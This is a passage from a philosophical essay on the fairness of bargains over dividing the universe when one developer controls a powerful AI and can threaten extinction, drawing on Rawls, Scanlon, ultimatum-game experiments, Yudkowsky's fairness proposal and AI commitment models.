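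Suppose extinction is the fallback because B himself would launch an unsafe system if A refused. Without B, A would have kept the present world, which might be worth 0.3 to her, so Gauthier's condition requires bargaining to start from 0.3 for her. Gauthier's bargaining rule matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when there are only two parties, so A should get about 48 per cent of the universe. If other developers would have killed everyone even without B, her starting point is zero and her share is 38 per cent. If the present world would have had an even chance of surviving without B, her starting point is 0.15 and her share is about 42 per cent, and in none of these cases does it fall to 0.3 per cent.

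B could try to escape the condition by pointing out that other companies are racing too. If ten companies are racing and any one of them would kill everyone, A would still be doomed if one company dropped out, so each company could claim that it had not made her position worse. The best response is to apply the test to all ten together. If none of them were racing, A would be safe, so none of them should benefit from the danger they have jointly created.

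People can also take unfair advantage of a danger they did not cause. A sailor who pushes a woman overboard and then charges to rescue her is plainly guilty, but it would still seem wrong for him to demand everything she owned if she had fallen in by accident. The philosopher Robert Goodin thinks that people have a duty to protect the vulnerable, whatever made them vulnerable. Matt Zwolinski, another philosopher, argues that even a hiker who got lost through her own poor planning can be exploited by a rescuer who demands her entire net worth. He adds that a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house after arson exploits nobody, even though the builder profits from a crime.

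The source of the danger therefore matters, but it can't be all that matters. If A is a rival developer whose own racing helped create the danger, B might have a claim to somewhat better terms. That alone wouldn't entitle B to take nearly everything.

Gauthier's condition limits what B may impose. It doesn't settle whether A must accept, because the people who would die if she refused are innocent even if B is guilty. The story of the masters and slaves suggests that whether to accept an agreement and whether to keep it are separate questions. A might have to accept B's terms to save everyone, but have no obligation to B to keep them once he could no longer threaten her.

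### Threat advantage

John Rawls argued that dividing things according to people's bargaining power, or "threat advantage", is not fairness. He was responding to an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, in which Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet, and each can hear the other through the wall. Luke hates it when both play at once, whereas Matthew would rather have the noise than silence. Braithwaite's bargaining solution gives Matthew 27 evenings for every 16 of Luke's, because Matthew has less to fear if they don't agree. Rawls's objection also applies to the result that whoever minds extinction least gets the largest share of the universe.

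In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls asks what principles people would accept "in an initial position of equality". They choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will turn out to be. In a later statement of his view, quoted by Otsuka (2025) in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Rawls says that a fair agreement between free and equal people has to remove the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time.

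Imagine someone choosing between agreements without knowing whether she will be A or B. If she thinks the odds are even, and we treat their utility scales as comparable, B's deal gives her an expected utility of 0.53, while giving A a quarter of the universe gives her 0.625. But if A stands for eight billion people and B for a company of eight thousand, she has about one chance in a million of being on B's side, so B's deal gives her only 0.056, compared with 0.577 from the Nash split. She would accept either agreement to avoid extinction, but she would have no reason to choose B's.

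Rawls rejected this sort of calculation for such an important choice. He argued that people behind the veil would concentrate on the worst position they might end up in, and would allow only inequalities that helped the worst off. This gives B his best reply, which is that if nobody would build a safe AI for less than 99.7 per cent of the universe, the inequality benefits A, because without it she would be dead.

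G. A. Cohen answers this kind of argument in *Incentives, Inequality, and Community*. He imagines a kidnapper who reasons that children should be with their parents, that this child will not be returned unless the parents pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The reasoning may be sound, but the kidnapper can't use it to justify himself, because he makes the second premise true. Similarly, if B would rather have two thirds of the universe than die, then 99.7 per cent is necessary only because he refuses to accept less. B's reply works better for investors or engineers who really would have done something else, although they too might prefer survival to a larger reward.

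Some people think of morality as a set of terms that benefit everyone, and they object that the strong will abandon any agreement that ignores their strength. That worry is less serious here if B, the stronger party, would die along with A without an agreement, because he then has no better alternative.

Yudkowsky uses a simpler test of impartiality. He imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for Dennis to own the world. Yudkowsky would let people advise the programmers, but would delete each adviser's own name from the advice before reading it. He also says he follows the advice he would give to terrorists who were building an AI and sincerely feared making a mistake. B could get round the deletion of his name by proposing that whoever builds the AI should have 99.7 per cent, but he would find it harder to recommend that rule to a rival who was about to finish first.

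### What A owes to everyone else

T. M. Scanlon's theory is the most helpful for distinguishing A's duties from B's. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. To decide whether a rejection is reasonable, we compare one person's objection to the principle with other people's objections to the alternatives.

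A can reasonably reject a principle that allows whoever controls a powerful AI to offer everyone else the least they will accept. She would object that she gets 0.52 less under B's deal than under the Nash split. B would object that a principle requiring the Nash split gives him 0.33 less than his deal. A's loss is larger, but these numbers are only a rough guide, because Scanlon compares reasons and not utilities. A also has the better reason, since B would still have most of the universe under the Nash split.

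If B's offer is final, a bystander who would die because A refused it has a much stronger objection to a principle that allows her to refuse than A has to accepting a small share. Scanlon thinks a similar complaint explains why a rescuer should save two people instead of one. Either of the two could object to a principle that let the rescuer toss a coin, because it would have permitted the same thing if he had not been there. Doggett disputes this argument in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments against Taurek*. If the argument works, a bystander can object in the same way to a principle that lets A decide as if only her own future and B's were at stake.

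Horton's principle about rescues that require no sacrifice leads to a similar conclusion. A could save everyone by accepting, and if refusing really means extinction, she would sacrifice nothing. Under this principle, A is therefore wrong to refuse a rescue, just as B is wrong to withhold one. B's unfairness doesn't release A from this duty, because she owes the rescue to the bystanders.

This is the best case for the third premise, but it works only if refusal could not lead to a better offer. If it could, A has to weigh her chance of fair terms against the risk to other people. Horton's principle also makes an exception when the rescue would violate a moral constraint. If B's plan included keeping artificial people as slaves, A could not assume that saving the people alive today justified helping to carry it out.

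The premise also doesn't support B when he appeals to it himself. If A and B were the only people in the world, he could hardly complain that she wronged him by refusing, since he could save them both by offering more. If billions of other people are also at risk, either A or B can prevent the disaster, A by accepting the offer or B by improving it. A bystander therefore has a complaint against both, but the complaint against B is stronger because he created the dilemma and could end it on fair terms.

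Outsiders with some power over the deal, such as governments, have duties of their own. Faraci argues that someone can consistently think that an exploitative employer acts wrongly and that other people should still not prevent the arrangement. By the same reasoning, a government that could block B's deal but not improve it should let it go ahead if blocking it would mean extinction. If the government could make B offer A a third, it would not have that excuse for leaving A with 0.3 per cent.

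## Can refusing unfair terms be rational when refusal risks extinction?

Once B has made a final offer, A may owe it to everyone else to accept. But B bases his offer on the answer he predicts, so A would get better terms if he expected her to refuse poor ones. However, he may expect this only if she really would refuse them.

### The ultimatum game

Economists study offers like B's with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, explain the standard prediction that a responder who cares only about her own money should accept any positive offer. The proposer can work this out, so he should offer her the smallest amount he can.

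If A will accept anything, B has no reason to offer as much as 0.3 per cent. If he expected her to refuse anything below a third, he would offer a third. Any split can be an equilibrium, in which neither party could gain by changing strategy alone. For example, A might refuse anything under 10 per cent while B offers exactly 10. The standard prediction discards every equilibrium except the worst one for A, because the others depend on her refusing lower offers, which she would have no reason to do if B actually made one.

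People do refuse unfair offers in experiments. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze ran the first such experiment, reported in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining* (1982), in which 21 pairs of people divided 4 or 10 German marks. According to Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37 per cent, and seven proposers offered an equal split. When the subjects played again a week later, the average fell to 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers. Güth and Kocher report that in later experiments proposers typically offered 40 to 50 per cent, and responders rejected most offers below 20 per cent. Proposers earned the most by offering around 40 per cent or half.

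A responder who rejects a poor offer loses money, but proposers make good offers partly because they expect responders to reject poor ones. A would like B to expect the same of A.

### Yudkowsky's proposal

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a rule for deciding which unfair terms to accept. He imagines two agents playing four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In each round, they get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The agents can read each other's source code, so they can predict each other and make binding agreements. Over the four rounds, each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both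 always defect, which is the fallback.

Suppose one agent offers to cooperate in three of the four rounds if the other cooperates in all four. The first agent would get 14 and the second 9. An agent that took any available gain would accept, since 9 is more than the 8 it would get by refusing. Yudkowsky thinks the second agent should refuse, because otherwise everyone who could read its code would offer it this bargain and never the equal one.

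But the other agent might honestly believe that (11, 13) is fair, and if both insisted on their own idea of fairness, they would end up with 8 each. Yudkowsky's solution is to refuse (11, 13) but accept something like (10, 11). The agent that accepts gets two points less than under the split it considers fair, but the other gets 11 instead of the 12 it could have had by agreeing to that split. An agent therefore never gains by claiming a different idea of fairness, and both still do better than the fallback.

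He suggests that each agent prepare a descending series of terms, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98), and look for a point where its series meets the other's. The fallback is only a last resort. The penalty also has to leave the other party worse off even after it uses its other options. For example, a customer who gets half as many goods at an unfairly low price loses nothing if she can buy the other half next door on the same terms.

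Yudkowsky assumes that some "magical" definition determines which split is fair, but he doesn't specify it. A commenter proposed the Nash bargaining solution.

### The formal version

*Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017) turns the idea into a general procedure. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes in which she does not feel exploited. The name is a little misleading, because the set may include outcomes in which she exploits others. The players consider only outcomes that are in everyone's fair set. They choose one where switching to any other outcome in this group would not make one player better off without making another worse off.

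The procedure works only if the fair sets overlap. To ensure this, it requires that each player has some response that leaves her unexploited, whatever the others do. These responses must also form a convex set and must not change abruptly when the others' behaviour changes slightly. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees at least one outcome in which no player is exploited. The procedure finds an efficient outcome by narrowing the overlap to the outcomes that are best for the first player, then narrowing those to the ones that are best for the second, and so on.

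One example involves two players with clashing ideas of fairness. If they cooperate with probabilities p and q, the first gets 2q − p and the second gets 2p − q, so always cooperating gives each of them 1. But each thinks it fair to cooperate only 90 per cent of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give her 1.1 and the other player 0.8. For every unit by which she falls short of 1.1, she insists that the other fall 0.1 below 0.8. Writing u₁ and u₂ for their payoffs, the first player therefore accepts an outcome only if

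u₂ ≤ 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u₁)

and the second has the same condition with the players swapped. The best outcome that satisfies both conditions gives each about 0.77. Their disagreement costs them nearly a quarter of what they could have had, but they still do far better than the zero they would get if neither cooperated.

In another example, one player considers any outcome fair as long as she cooperates. The procedure then gives no way to choose between full cooperation and an outcome in which the other player fully exploits her. A is in this position if she would accept anything better than extinction.

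### Refusing at random

A can't answer B's final offer with terms slightly worse for both of them. But she can refuse with a certain probability, as another commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested. An agent that considers (12, 12) fair could accept (11, 13) with a probability of 80 per cent. The other agent then expects

0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12

which is no more than the fair split would have given it. The agent that randomises expects 10.4, so it still does better than the fallback.

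Suppose A takes the Nash split as her standard of fairness. It gives B 0.667, and his own deal gives him 0.997 if she accepts. To make him prefer the Nash split, she must accept his deal with a probability below

0.667 / 0.997 ≈ 67 per cent

so the policy requires at least a 33 per cent chance of extinction if he goes ahead with his deal. Better offers call for less. If B offered 30 per cent of the universe, she would need to refuse only about 5 per cent of the time, and at 10 per cent, about 26 per cent of the time.

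If B believes her and offers a third, nobody dies. If he ignores her, her expected utility falls only from 0.056 to 0.037. The policy therefore raises her expected utility if he is at least 3.4 per cent likely to respond to it. But at 3.4 per cent, the overall risk of extinction would be about 32 per cent. Even if B were 90 per cent likely to respond, the risk would be 3.3 per cent, or an expected 265 million deaths in a population of eight billion.

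A could make the policy safer by insisting on less than she thinks fair.

| Share A insists on | A's utility if B agrees | Smallest chance of extinction if B makes his deal anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.22 | 4.7% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 9.7% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 19.8% |
| 33.3% | 0.58 | 33.1% |

By insisting on 10 per cent, A would get more than half of her Nash utility at less than a third of the risk. The first few per cent of the universe matter most to her, and B loses very little by giving them up, so a small threat is enough to get them. If she is going to threaten refusal at all, insisting on 10 per cent seems a much better policy than holding out for a third.

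### Would B believe her?

The threat works only if B believes it. If B thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that A will follow her policy, she has to refuse his deal 66 per cent of the time to deter him. If he puts the chance below 33 per cent, even a policy of always refusing won't deter him.

There is good reason to doubt that A would refuse, since she gains nothing by carrying out a threat that has already failed. Nor would refusing help her next time. Güth and Kocher describe experiments in which responders had to answer before seeing the offer, and a few said no. They seem to have done so mainly to discourage proposers from exploiting other responders, but after extinction there would be no other responders to protect.

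Anger makes some threats believable, because an angry person may refuse even when refusing is pointless. But anger is an unreliable source of bargaining power because it can fade. In an experiment by Grimm and Mengel that Güth and Kocher describe, responders rejected fewer unfair offers when they had to wait before answering. People negotiating over the future would probably have advisers and time to calm down.

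In Yudkowsky's setting, each agent can read the other's code before making an offer. An agent benefits from its policy of refusing unfair terms because the other agent predicts it, so neither anger nor a later round is needed. The same could work between A and B in a single round if he could see that she was bound to her policy while he still had time to change his offer.

Some decision theorists think that A wouldn't need to bind herself. According to updateless decision theory, an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning what situation it was in. If refusing was part of the best policy at the start, A should refuse even after B has made his offer. But B still has to believe that she would refuse.

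### Commitments between AIs

AIs may be able to make commitments that people cannot. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) models how two AI agents, Alice and Bob, might use such commitments. Before they bargain, each can bind itself to limits on the program it will use to bargain, such as never accepting less than half. Each can also choose whether to learn about the other's commitments, or take time to think and develop better ways of committing. Bargaining begins when each knows which program the other has chosen. The programs then report their demands and what each will do if talks fail. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50 per cent and Bob one for 70, the talks fail and each agent does what its program reported.

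Each program can make its demands depend on the other program. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise she accepts no less than half, and fights if they disagree. If B's AI ran this program, it would leave A nothing when it could prove that she would give in, but would settle for an equal split if she were committed to half.

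If B has already bound himself to 99.7 per cent when he learns of A's policy, the policy can't improve her terms and only creates a 33 per cent risk of extinction. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit early. DiGiovanni suggests that Alice could protect herself by making sure she can't learn of Bob's commitments until she is ready to make her own. If Bob realises that he can't influence her, he has less reason to commit to a high demand. But Bob can do the same, and they may both be bound to demands that total more than there is to divide.

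Many bargaining models rule out such a clash by assuming that the parties reach an equilibrium. DiGiovanni's model doesn't assume this, so two capable agents can bring about a disaster that both wanted to avoid. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that only two agents interact at a time. Both assumptions are optimistic for negotiations over the future.

An AI might prove its commitments with interpretability tools, which reveal how a model works internally, or by letting outsiders audit the written rules its developers train it to follow. If A is a government or the general public, she has no code to show. She could pass a law forbidding her negotiators to accept less than a tenth of the universe, but B might reasonably expect her to repeal it if the alternative was extinction. Handing the decision to her own AI would be more convincing, but she would then be trusting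 it with everyone's lives.

### When honest ideas of fairness collide

Refusing at random is also dangerous when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. Suppose A and B hold different but respectable views of fairness. A favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives her 38 per cent of the universe, and B favours maximising total utility, which gives her 25 per cent. If B offers 25 per cent, A's policy allows her to accept with a probability of at most 0.618/0.75, or about 82 per cent. A disagreement about 13 per cent of the universe would therefore create at least an 18 per cent chance of extinction.

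They could use a much safer penalty, because the universe is divisible. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that each party should get what the other thinks it deserves. A would get the 25 per cent that B considers fair for her, and B would get the 62 per cent that A considers fair for him. The remaining 13 per cent would go unused, but everyone would survive. If B insisted that A deserves only 0.3 per cent and A held to the Nash split, she would get 0.3 per cent and almost a third of the universe would go unused. B would get two thirds and would have gained nothing by making the extreme claim.

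Another commenter objected that B wouldn't lose anything by making the extreme claim either, so a "pirate", who likes to harm others whenever he can do so without harming himself, would make it just to spite A. Yudkowsky's version deals with pirates by making the other party slightly worse off with each step away from the fair split. A could insist that B leave a little more of the universe idle, so that B ended up with slightly less than two thirds.

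Penalties of this kind seem clearly better than random refusal when both parties honestly want to settle. But they require B to accept the penalty and A to be able to check that B's AI leaves the idle part alone. If B won't agree and repeats his final offer, A must again choose between accepting it and risking extinction.

B may also see A's threat to refuse his deal as blackmail if he sincerely thinks the deal is fair. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a rational agent doesn't give in to blackmail, so B would then hold out on the same principle as A. Yudkowsky's proposal prevents this only if their ideas of fairness are close enough for them to compromise. It also covers only two parties. A commenter asked whether, with more than two, some should be able to get more than a fair share at the expense of others, and the discussion leaves the question open.

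### The people who had no say

The refusal would also kill people who took no part in the bargaining. Experiments give little reason to expect the negotiators to protect them. Güth and Kocher describe a 1998 experiment by Güth and van Damme in which a proposer divided money among himself, a responder and a third player with no say. Neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care much about the third player. A later experiment, run through a newspaper, found some concern for the third player.

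A could reply that she is bargaining on these people's behalf. If she represents billions of people who all share her preferences, they too would gain in expectation from the policy as long as B had more than a 3.4 per cent chance of responding to it, so they might authorise her in advance to take the risk. But many people would probably be content with long and decent lives whether A's side got a third of the universe or a three-hundredth. The policy exposes them to extinction and offers them nothing in return, so they would have good reason to vote against it.

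### Do people still refuse when the stakes are high?

Turning down a tenth of 10 marks costs little, and B may hope that A will behave differently when the stakes are much higher. For years experimenters found surprisingly little sign of this. *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?* recounts that Lisa Cameron multiplied the stakes by 40 in Indonesia without changing what proposers offered. Munier and Zaharia multiplied them by 50 and found that responders would accept less, although the offers hardly changed. Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016) surveyed this research in *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games* and found no consistent result. Several of the theories they discuss nevertheless predict that rejections will disappear when the stakes are high enough. In a model by the economist Matthew Rabin, for instance, the satisfaction a person can get from fairness is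 limited, while the satisfaction from money is not.

Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, tested much higher stakes in Indian villages. They varied the sum by a factor of 1,000, up to 20,000 rupees (about $410), which was a little more than a year's average income in the area. To get enough low offers to study, they told proposers that the rational choice was the lowest possible positive offer, and almost all the offers were below 30 per cent. As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected less often. According to a summary in *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)*, responders still rejected more than a quarter of offers when about a month's income was at stake, but only one in 24 at the highest stakes.

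This supports B's belief that A will probably give in. But even a small chance of refusal would worry him, because he would die too. If A had a one in 24 chance of refusing his deal, he would do better to offer her any share up to about 4.5 per cent that she was certain to accept. A 4.5 per cent share would give her nearly four times the utility of his original deal. If she refused as often as the villagers did over a month's income, he would do better to offer as much as 25 per cent.

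With only 24 offers, the true rejection rate at the highest stakes could easily be several times higher or close to zero. The villagers were also offered far more than 0.3 per cent, and responders in these games generally reject lower offers more often. On the other hand, a villager who refused lost only a windfall, whereas A would lose her life.

A might also be more willing to accept an offer from B's AI than from B himself. In an experiment reported in *Money talks*, people rejected 34 per cent of offers from humans but only 18 per cent of offers from computers.

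### Extortion in a climate game

*Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016) studied a situation more like a shared catastrophe. In the study, 630 students played a game about preventing dangerous climate change. Each student started with €40 and could pay part of it into a common account over ten rounds. If the group reached its target, which required an average of €20 each, everyone kept what they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing their remaining money. The groups had either six or 18 players, and some of the larger groups were divided into six "countries" of three players, with a representative making the payments for each country. Every group played the game three times.

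Some players consistently paid less than their fair share and left others to make up the difference. The Max Planck Society's *Voters prefer to be represented by extortioners* (2016) quotes Milinski as saying that the fair players had to choose "between little or nothing", much as A does. They often chose little, paying enough extra to cover the shortfall in 73 of the 135 games. The proportion of groups that reached the target rose from 40 per cent in the first game to 56 and then 67 per cent. The selfish players' contributions barely changed, and they ended up with more money.

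People tolerate extortion less when resisting it costs them little. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), people played against opponents that followed an extortionate strategy, and punished them by refusing to cooperate fully, although this also cost the players money. Milinski and colleagues suggest that people tolerated extortion in the climate game because resisting it put their entire payoff at risk. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion worked only where it was part of an equilibrium, and that elsewhere it made cooperation collapse. This doesn't help A, because even the most unequal split is an equilibrium in the ultimatum game.

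However, the fair players accepted terms far better than B's. In one group that just reached its target, three selfish players paid €44 in total and three fair players paid €76, which left the fair players with €44 of the remaining €120, or about 37 per cent. They could also watch the others' payments and adjust their own over ten rounds, while A must give a single answer. In the groups of 18 without representatives, the fair players showed no significant tendency to compensate for the selfish ones, which is a bad sign for anything that depends on the restraint of billions of people.

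Electing representatives can also make deadlock more likely. After the first game, re-elected representatives had paid in less, on average, than those who were voted out. About 40 per cent of all players used extortion, and Milinski thinks this is probably close to the upper limit, because extortioners who met too many others like themselves would block every agreement. If voters on both sides of a negotiation over the future chose their toughest candidates, A's representative might really be willing to refuse B's deal, but B's might be just as unwilling to improve it. Even in the climate game, where everyone could see what they would lose by failing, groups missed the target in 62 of the 135 games.

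## What would a fairer agreement cost those who hold the advantage?

If B offered A more, she would not have to choose between a poor deal and a risk of extinction, so it matters how much he would lose by doing so. Raising her share from 0.3 to 10 per cent would increase her utility more than fivefold, from 0.056 to 0.316, and lower his from 0.997 to 0.900.

B loses about a tenth of his utility because he has constant returns. If his utility were the square root of his share, as A's is, he would lose only about 5 per cent. He would lose even less if he got most of what he wanted from a small part of the universe. Suppose his utility rises steadily to 0.9 over the first 1 per cent of the universe, then by another 0.1 over the remaining 99 per cent. The table shows his loss in each case, compared with the deal that leaves A 0.3 per cent.

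| A's share | A's utility | B's loss with constant returns | B's loss with square-root utility | B's loss if 1% nearly satisfies him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.32 | 9.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 33.3% | 0.58 | 33% | 18% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 0.71 | 50% | 29% | 5.0% |

If 1 per cent of the universe would nearly satisfy B, he could give away half of it and lose little that he values. So whether A has to choose between an unfair future and none depends a great deal on what B wants the universe for.

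### The argument from abundance

In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked what would happen if humanity suddenly had a thousand times as many resources. He thought fighting over them might come to seem silly, since cooperation would be a safer way to end up much better off, and he sets out the reasoning in an article of the same name (2024). "Paretotopian" outcomes are futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off. This is a stricter test than being better than extinction, and B's deal fails it if the present world is worth more than 0.056 to A.

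In Drexler's example, two actors divide a stock of resources, and each values every doubling of its own resources equally, which economists call logarithmic utility. Suppose each holds half of today's stock. If the stock grows by half, an actor that takes 90 per cent of the new total gains about two and a half times as much utility as one that takes 50 per cent. If the stock grows a thousandfold, the actor that takes 90 per cent gains only about 8.5 per cent more utility than one that takes half.

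Trying to take more also risks a fight. If a fight would leave an actor with only what it has today, the actor should accept up to a 59 per cent risk of one to get the larger share when growth is modest, but only 8 per cent when growth is thousandfold. At 3.5 per cent a year, which Drexler gives as the usual rate of world economic growth, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years. AI might make it happen soon enough to affect decisions people make now.

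Drexler acknowledges that, under logarithmic utility, raising an actor's share from 50 to 90 per cent adds the same amount of utility whatever the size of the total. The increase seems small only compared with the enormous gain that both actors make anyway. He answers that people judge outcomes relative to their current position. Someone living on $100,000 a year would be much keener to get $200,000 than to get $200 million instead of $100 million. It is therefore important that the actors settle the whole division in one decision. If they divided the gains a little at a time, each round would resemble the case of modest growth, in which greed is advantageous.

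None of this helps much if an actor has constant returns. To get 90 per cent instead of 50, B would accept a 44 per cent risk of losing everything, and he would accept the same risk if the universe were a thousand times larger. Drexler also concedes that greater wealth only partly reduces the desire for status, and that people who want power over others remain a problem. He thinks actors with very unequal resources could still be safe from one another, though he says this needs further study. If he is wrong, A's 10 per cent might be worth much less than 0.316 to her, because B could later take it back.

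### Wants that never run out

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives a reason to expect more people like B in a rich future. People who become extremely wealthy soon satisfy their ordinary wants, then spend the rest of their money on whatever they tire of most slowly. That might be helping others, but it could also be making copies of themselves, if they value 2,000 blissful copies twice as much as 1,000, or collecting galaxies as other people collect coins. And if two rivals each wanted the larger galactic art installation, no amount of resources could satisfy both.

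Giving by today's billionaires is weak evidence of what people would do with galaxies they had no use for. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. It puts their giving at about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income, even though they have already met every ordinary personal want. But the comparison is rough, because owners may keep their wealth for the control it gives them over companies.

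Forethought points out that the timing of a bargain matters for the same reason. Take the version of B who is nearly satisfied with 1 per cent of the universe. If he bargains while he could still lose everything to extinction, the Nash solution gives him only that 1 per cent and A the other 99.

Now suppose he has already secured his 1 per cent, whatever happens. He is bargaining only over the last 0.1 of his utility, which rises in proportion to his share, so he behaves like the original B. The Nash solution gives A a third of what remains, or 33 per cent of the universe. Outsiders therefore have a strong reason to settle terms before the people in control of AI have secured everything they need.

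### Wanting different things

Dividing the universe by percentage is crude because groups may want different parts of it. Forethought imagines a society in which most people have fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group wants as much total well-being as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of utopia, while the smaller group took all the other galaxies it could reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted, although the majority would have a tiny fraction of the resources. If A's wants were like the majority's, she would have little reason to complain about 0.3 per cent, provided it included the part she wanted.

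Sometimes the parties can even use the same resources to get what each of them wants. People who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom might agree to create a society of beings who have plenty of both. *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, which accompanies the essay, raises the possibility of a compromise between people who want the future to stay recognisably human and people who hope for something radically different.

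London and Mohseni (2025) argue in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that parties can discover bargains of this kind by thinking harder about what they want. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and expect to split it. On reflection, the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so both can do better than half an orange each.

In a simple version of their model, each party's utility is

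w·v(x₁) + (1 − w)·v(x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are its shares of the two parts of the resource, w is the weight it puts on the first part, and v measures the value of a share of either part. Before they reflect, the parties can only divide the resource as a whole, so x₁ = x₂. If v is the square root, an equal split is worth 0.71 to each. Suppose they then discover that one puts 80 per cent of the weight on the first part and the other puts 80 per cent on the second. The Nash solution now gives each of them 94 per cent of the part it prefers, and both utilities rise to 0.82.

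London and Mohseni's theorem concerns what the parties can expect before they know what they will discover. It states that both parties' expected Nash payoffs rise under these conditions:

- The original bargaining problem is symmetric and the fallbacks are equal.
- Both parties have strictly diminishing returns to each part.
- There is some chance that they will turn out to weight the parts differently.
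- On average, they expect reflection to leave the value of an undivided share unchanged.
- Reflection costs almost nothing.

They also find that the expected gain grows as the parties' preferences diverge. It is largest when one party cares about the first part exactly as much as the other cares about the second.

The proof assumes that a larger agreement set never lowers either party's Nash payoff. This isn't always true, because a discovery that makes A easier to satisfy can leave B worse off. The theorem's conclusion still holds without the assumption in a natural special case, where the two parts are equally valuable and the parties are equally likely to have each other's preferences. If an equal split of the whole is worth c to each, any improvement for both raises the product of their gains, which pushes the sum of their utilities above 2c. By symmetry, each can expect half of that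 sum, which is more than c.

A and B don't meet the theorem's conditions, since their utility functions differ and B has constant returns. Time may also be short. In the square-root example, pausing to reflect is worthwhile only if it adds less than a 14 per cent risk of extinction. And the theorem applies to the Nash solution. If B can still make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, he can leave A at 0.056 and keep everything they gain by understanding their wants better.

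For trade to bring large gains, the parties' different goals must also require different resources. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both value worship but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship can serve both gods. If A and B both wanted all the galaxies and disagreed only about what to do with them, giving one up would still be a complete loss for either of them. Forethought considers large gains from trade unlikely when most people's values are like this.

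### Equal weights as a focal point

A focal point, in Thomas Schelling's sense, is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it. Defenders of CEV often present equal weight for every living person as the focal point for deciding what AI should do. According to Arbital, one purpose of including everyone is to avoid a "slap-fight" over world domination. Alice might like the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes instead of Bob's, but she can't easily persuade Carol to support this. Unless Carol has a reason to think that Alice's wishes are closer to her own than Bob's are, she may as well ask for everyone's wishes to count, including hers.

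*Aligned to whom?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar case. It recommends extrapolating all living humans because that is an obvious default that people who disagree can settle on, though not necessarily the ideal. It also advises world leaders to avoid any proposal that would encourage others to race.

Equal weights would leave people whose wants are soon satisfied with no motive to race, but would do less to deter people with constant returns. Suppose that ten developers are racing with equal chances of winning, that the race has an 80 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a winner who survives takes the universe. Each developer then has a 2 per cent chance of getting everything. A developer with constant returns would stop racing in exchange for any guaranteed share above 2 per cent, but equal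 weights would give a company of 8,000 people only about a millionth.

All ten developers would stop racing in return for a little over 20 per cent of the universe between them, leaving almost 80 per cent for everybody else. In this model, the total share they need equals the chance that the race would end well, however many developers there are. B's 99.7 per cent is therefore far more than he would need to stop racing, unless he thinks the race is almost perfectly safe and he is bound to win it. Optimism could still make agreement impossible, because if each of the ten believed it had a 30 per cent chance of winning safely, together they would demand 300 per cent of the universe.

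*Aligned to whom?* would put the chance of a good ending close to zero. The paper argues that nobody who builds a superintelligence with today's methods would control it, so there is no prize to divide and racing is suicidal. In its view, leaders should first agree not to build superintelligence and decide later whose values it should serve, because "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity except the survival of humanity." B's offer ties survival to a claim to nearly the whole universe. If countries can agree to halt without first agreeing on shares, A can reject the offer and still support the halt.

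Two participants in a 2025 online exchange disagreed about whether equal weights are a realistic outcome. One called equal weight for each living human the most natural focal point and compared it to one person, one vote. He expected people to want to audit the AI's instructions, which favours principles simple enough for everyone to check. He also thought that if the leading parties tried to give themselves much more weight, others would panic and race, and humanity would probably lose the future in the struggle.

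The other participant couldn't think of any bargaining problem that people had settled by weighting everyone in the world equally. He thought it far more likely that a few powerful people, some representing countries, would negotiate an ad hoc division. Others in the discussion added that governments rarely hold referendums on their most important decisions. Liberal democracy may also have spread partly because rulers needed productive citizens, and advanced AI could remove that need.

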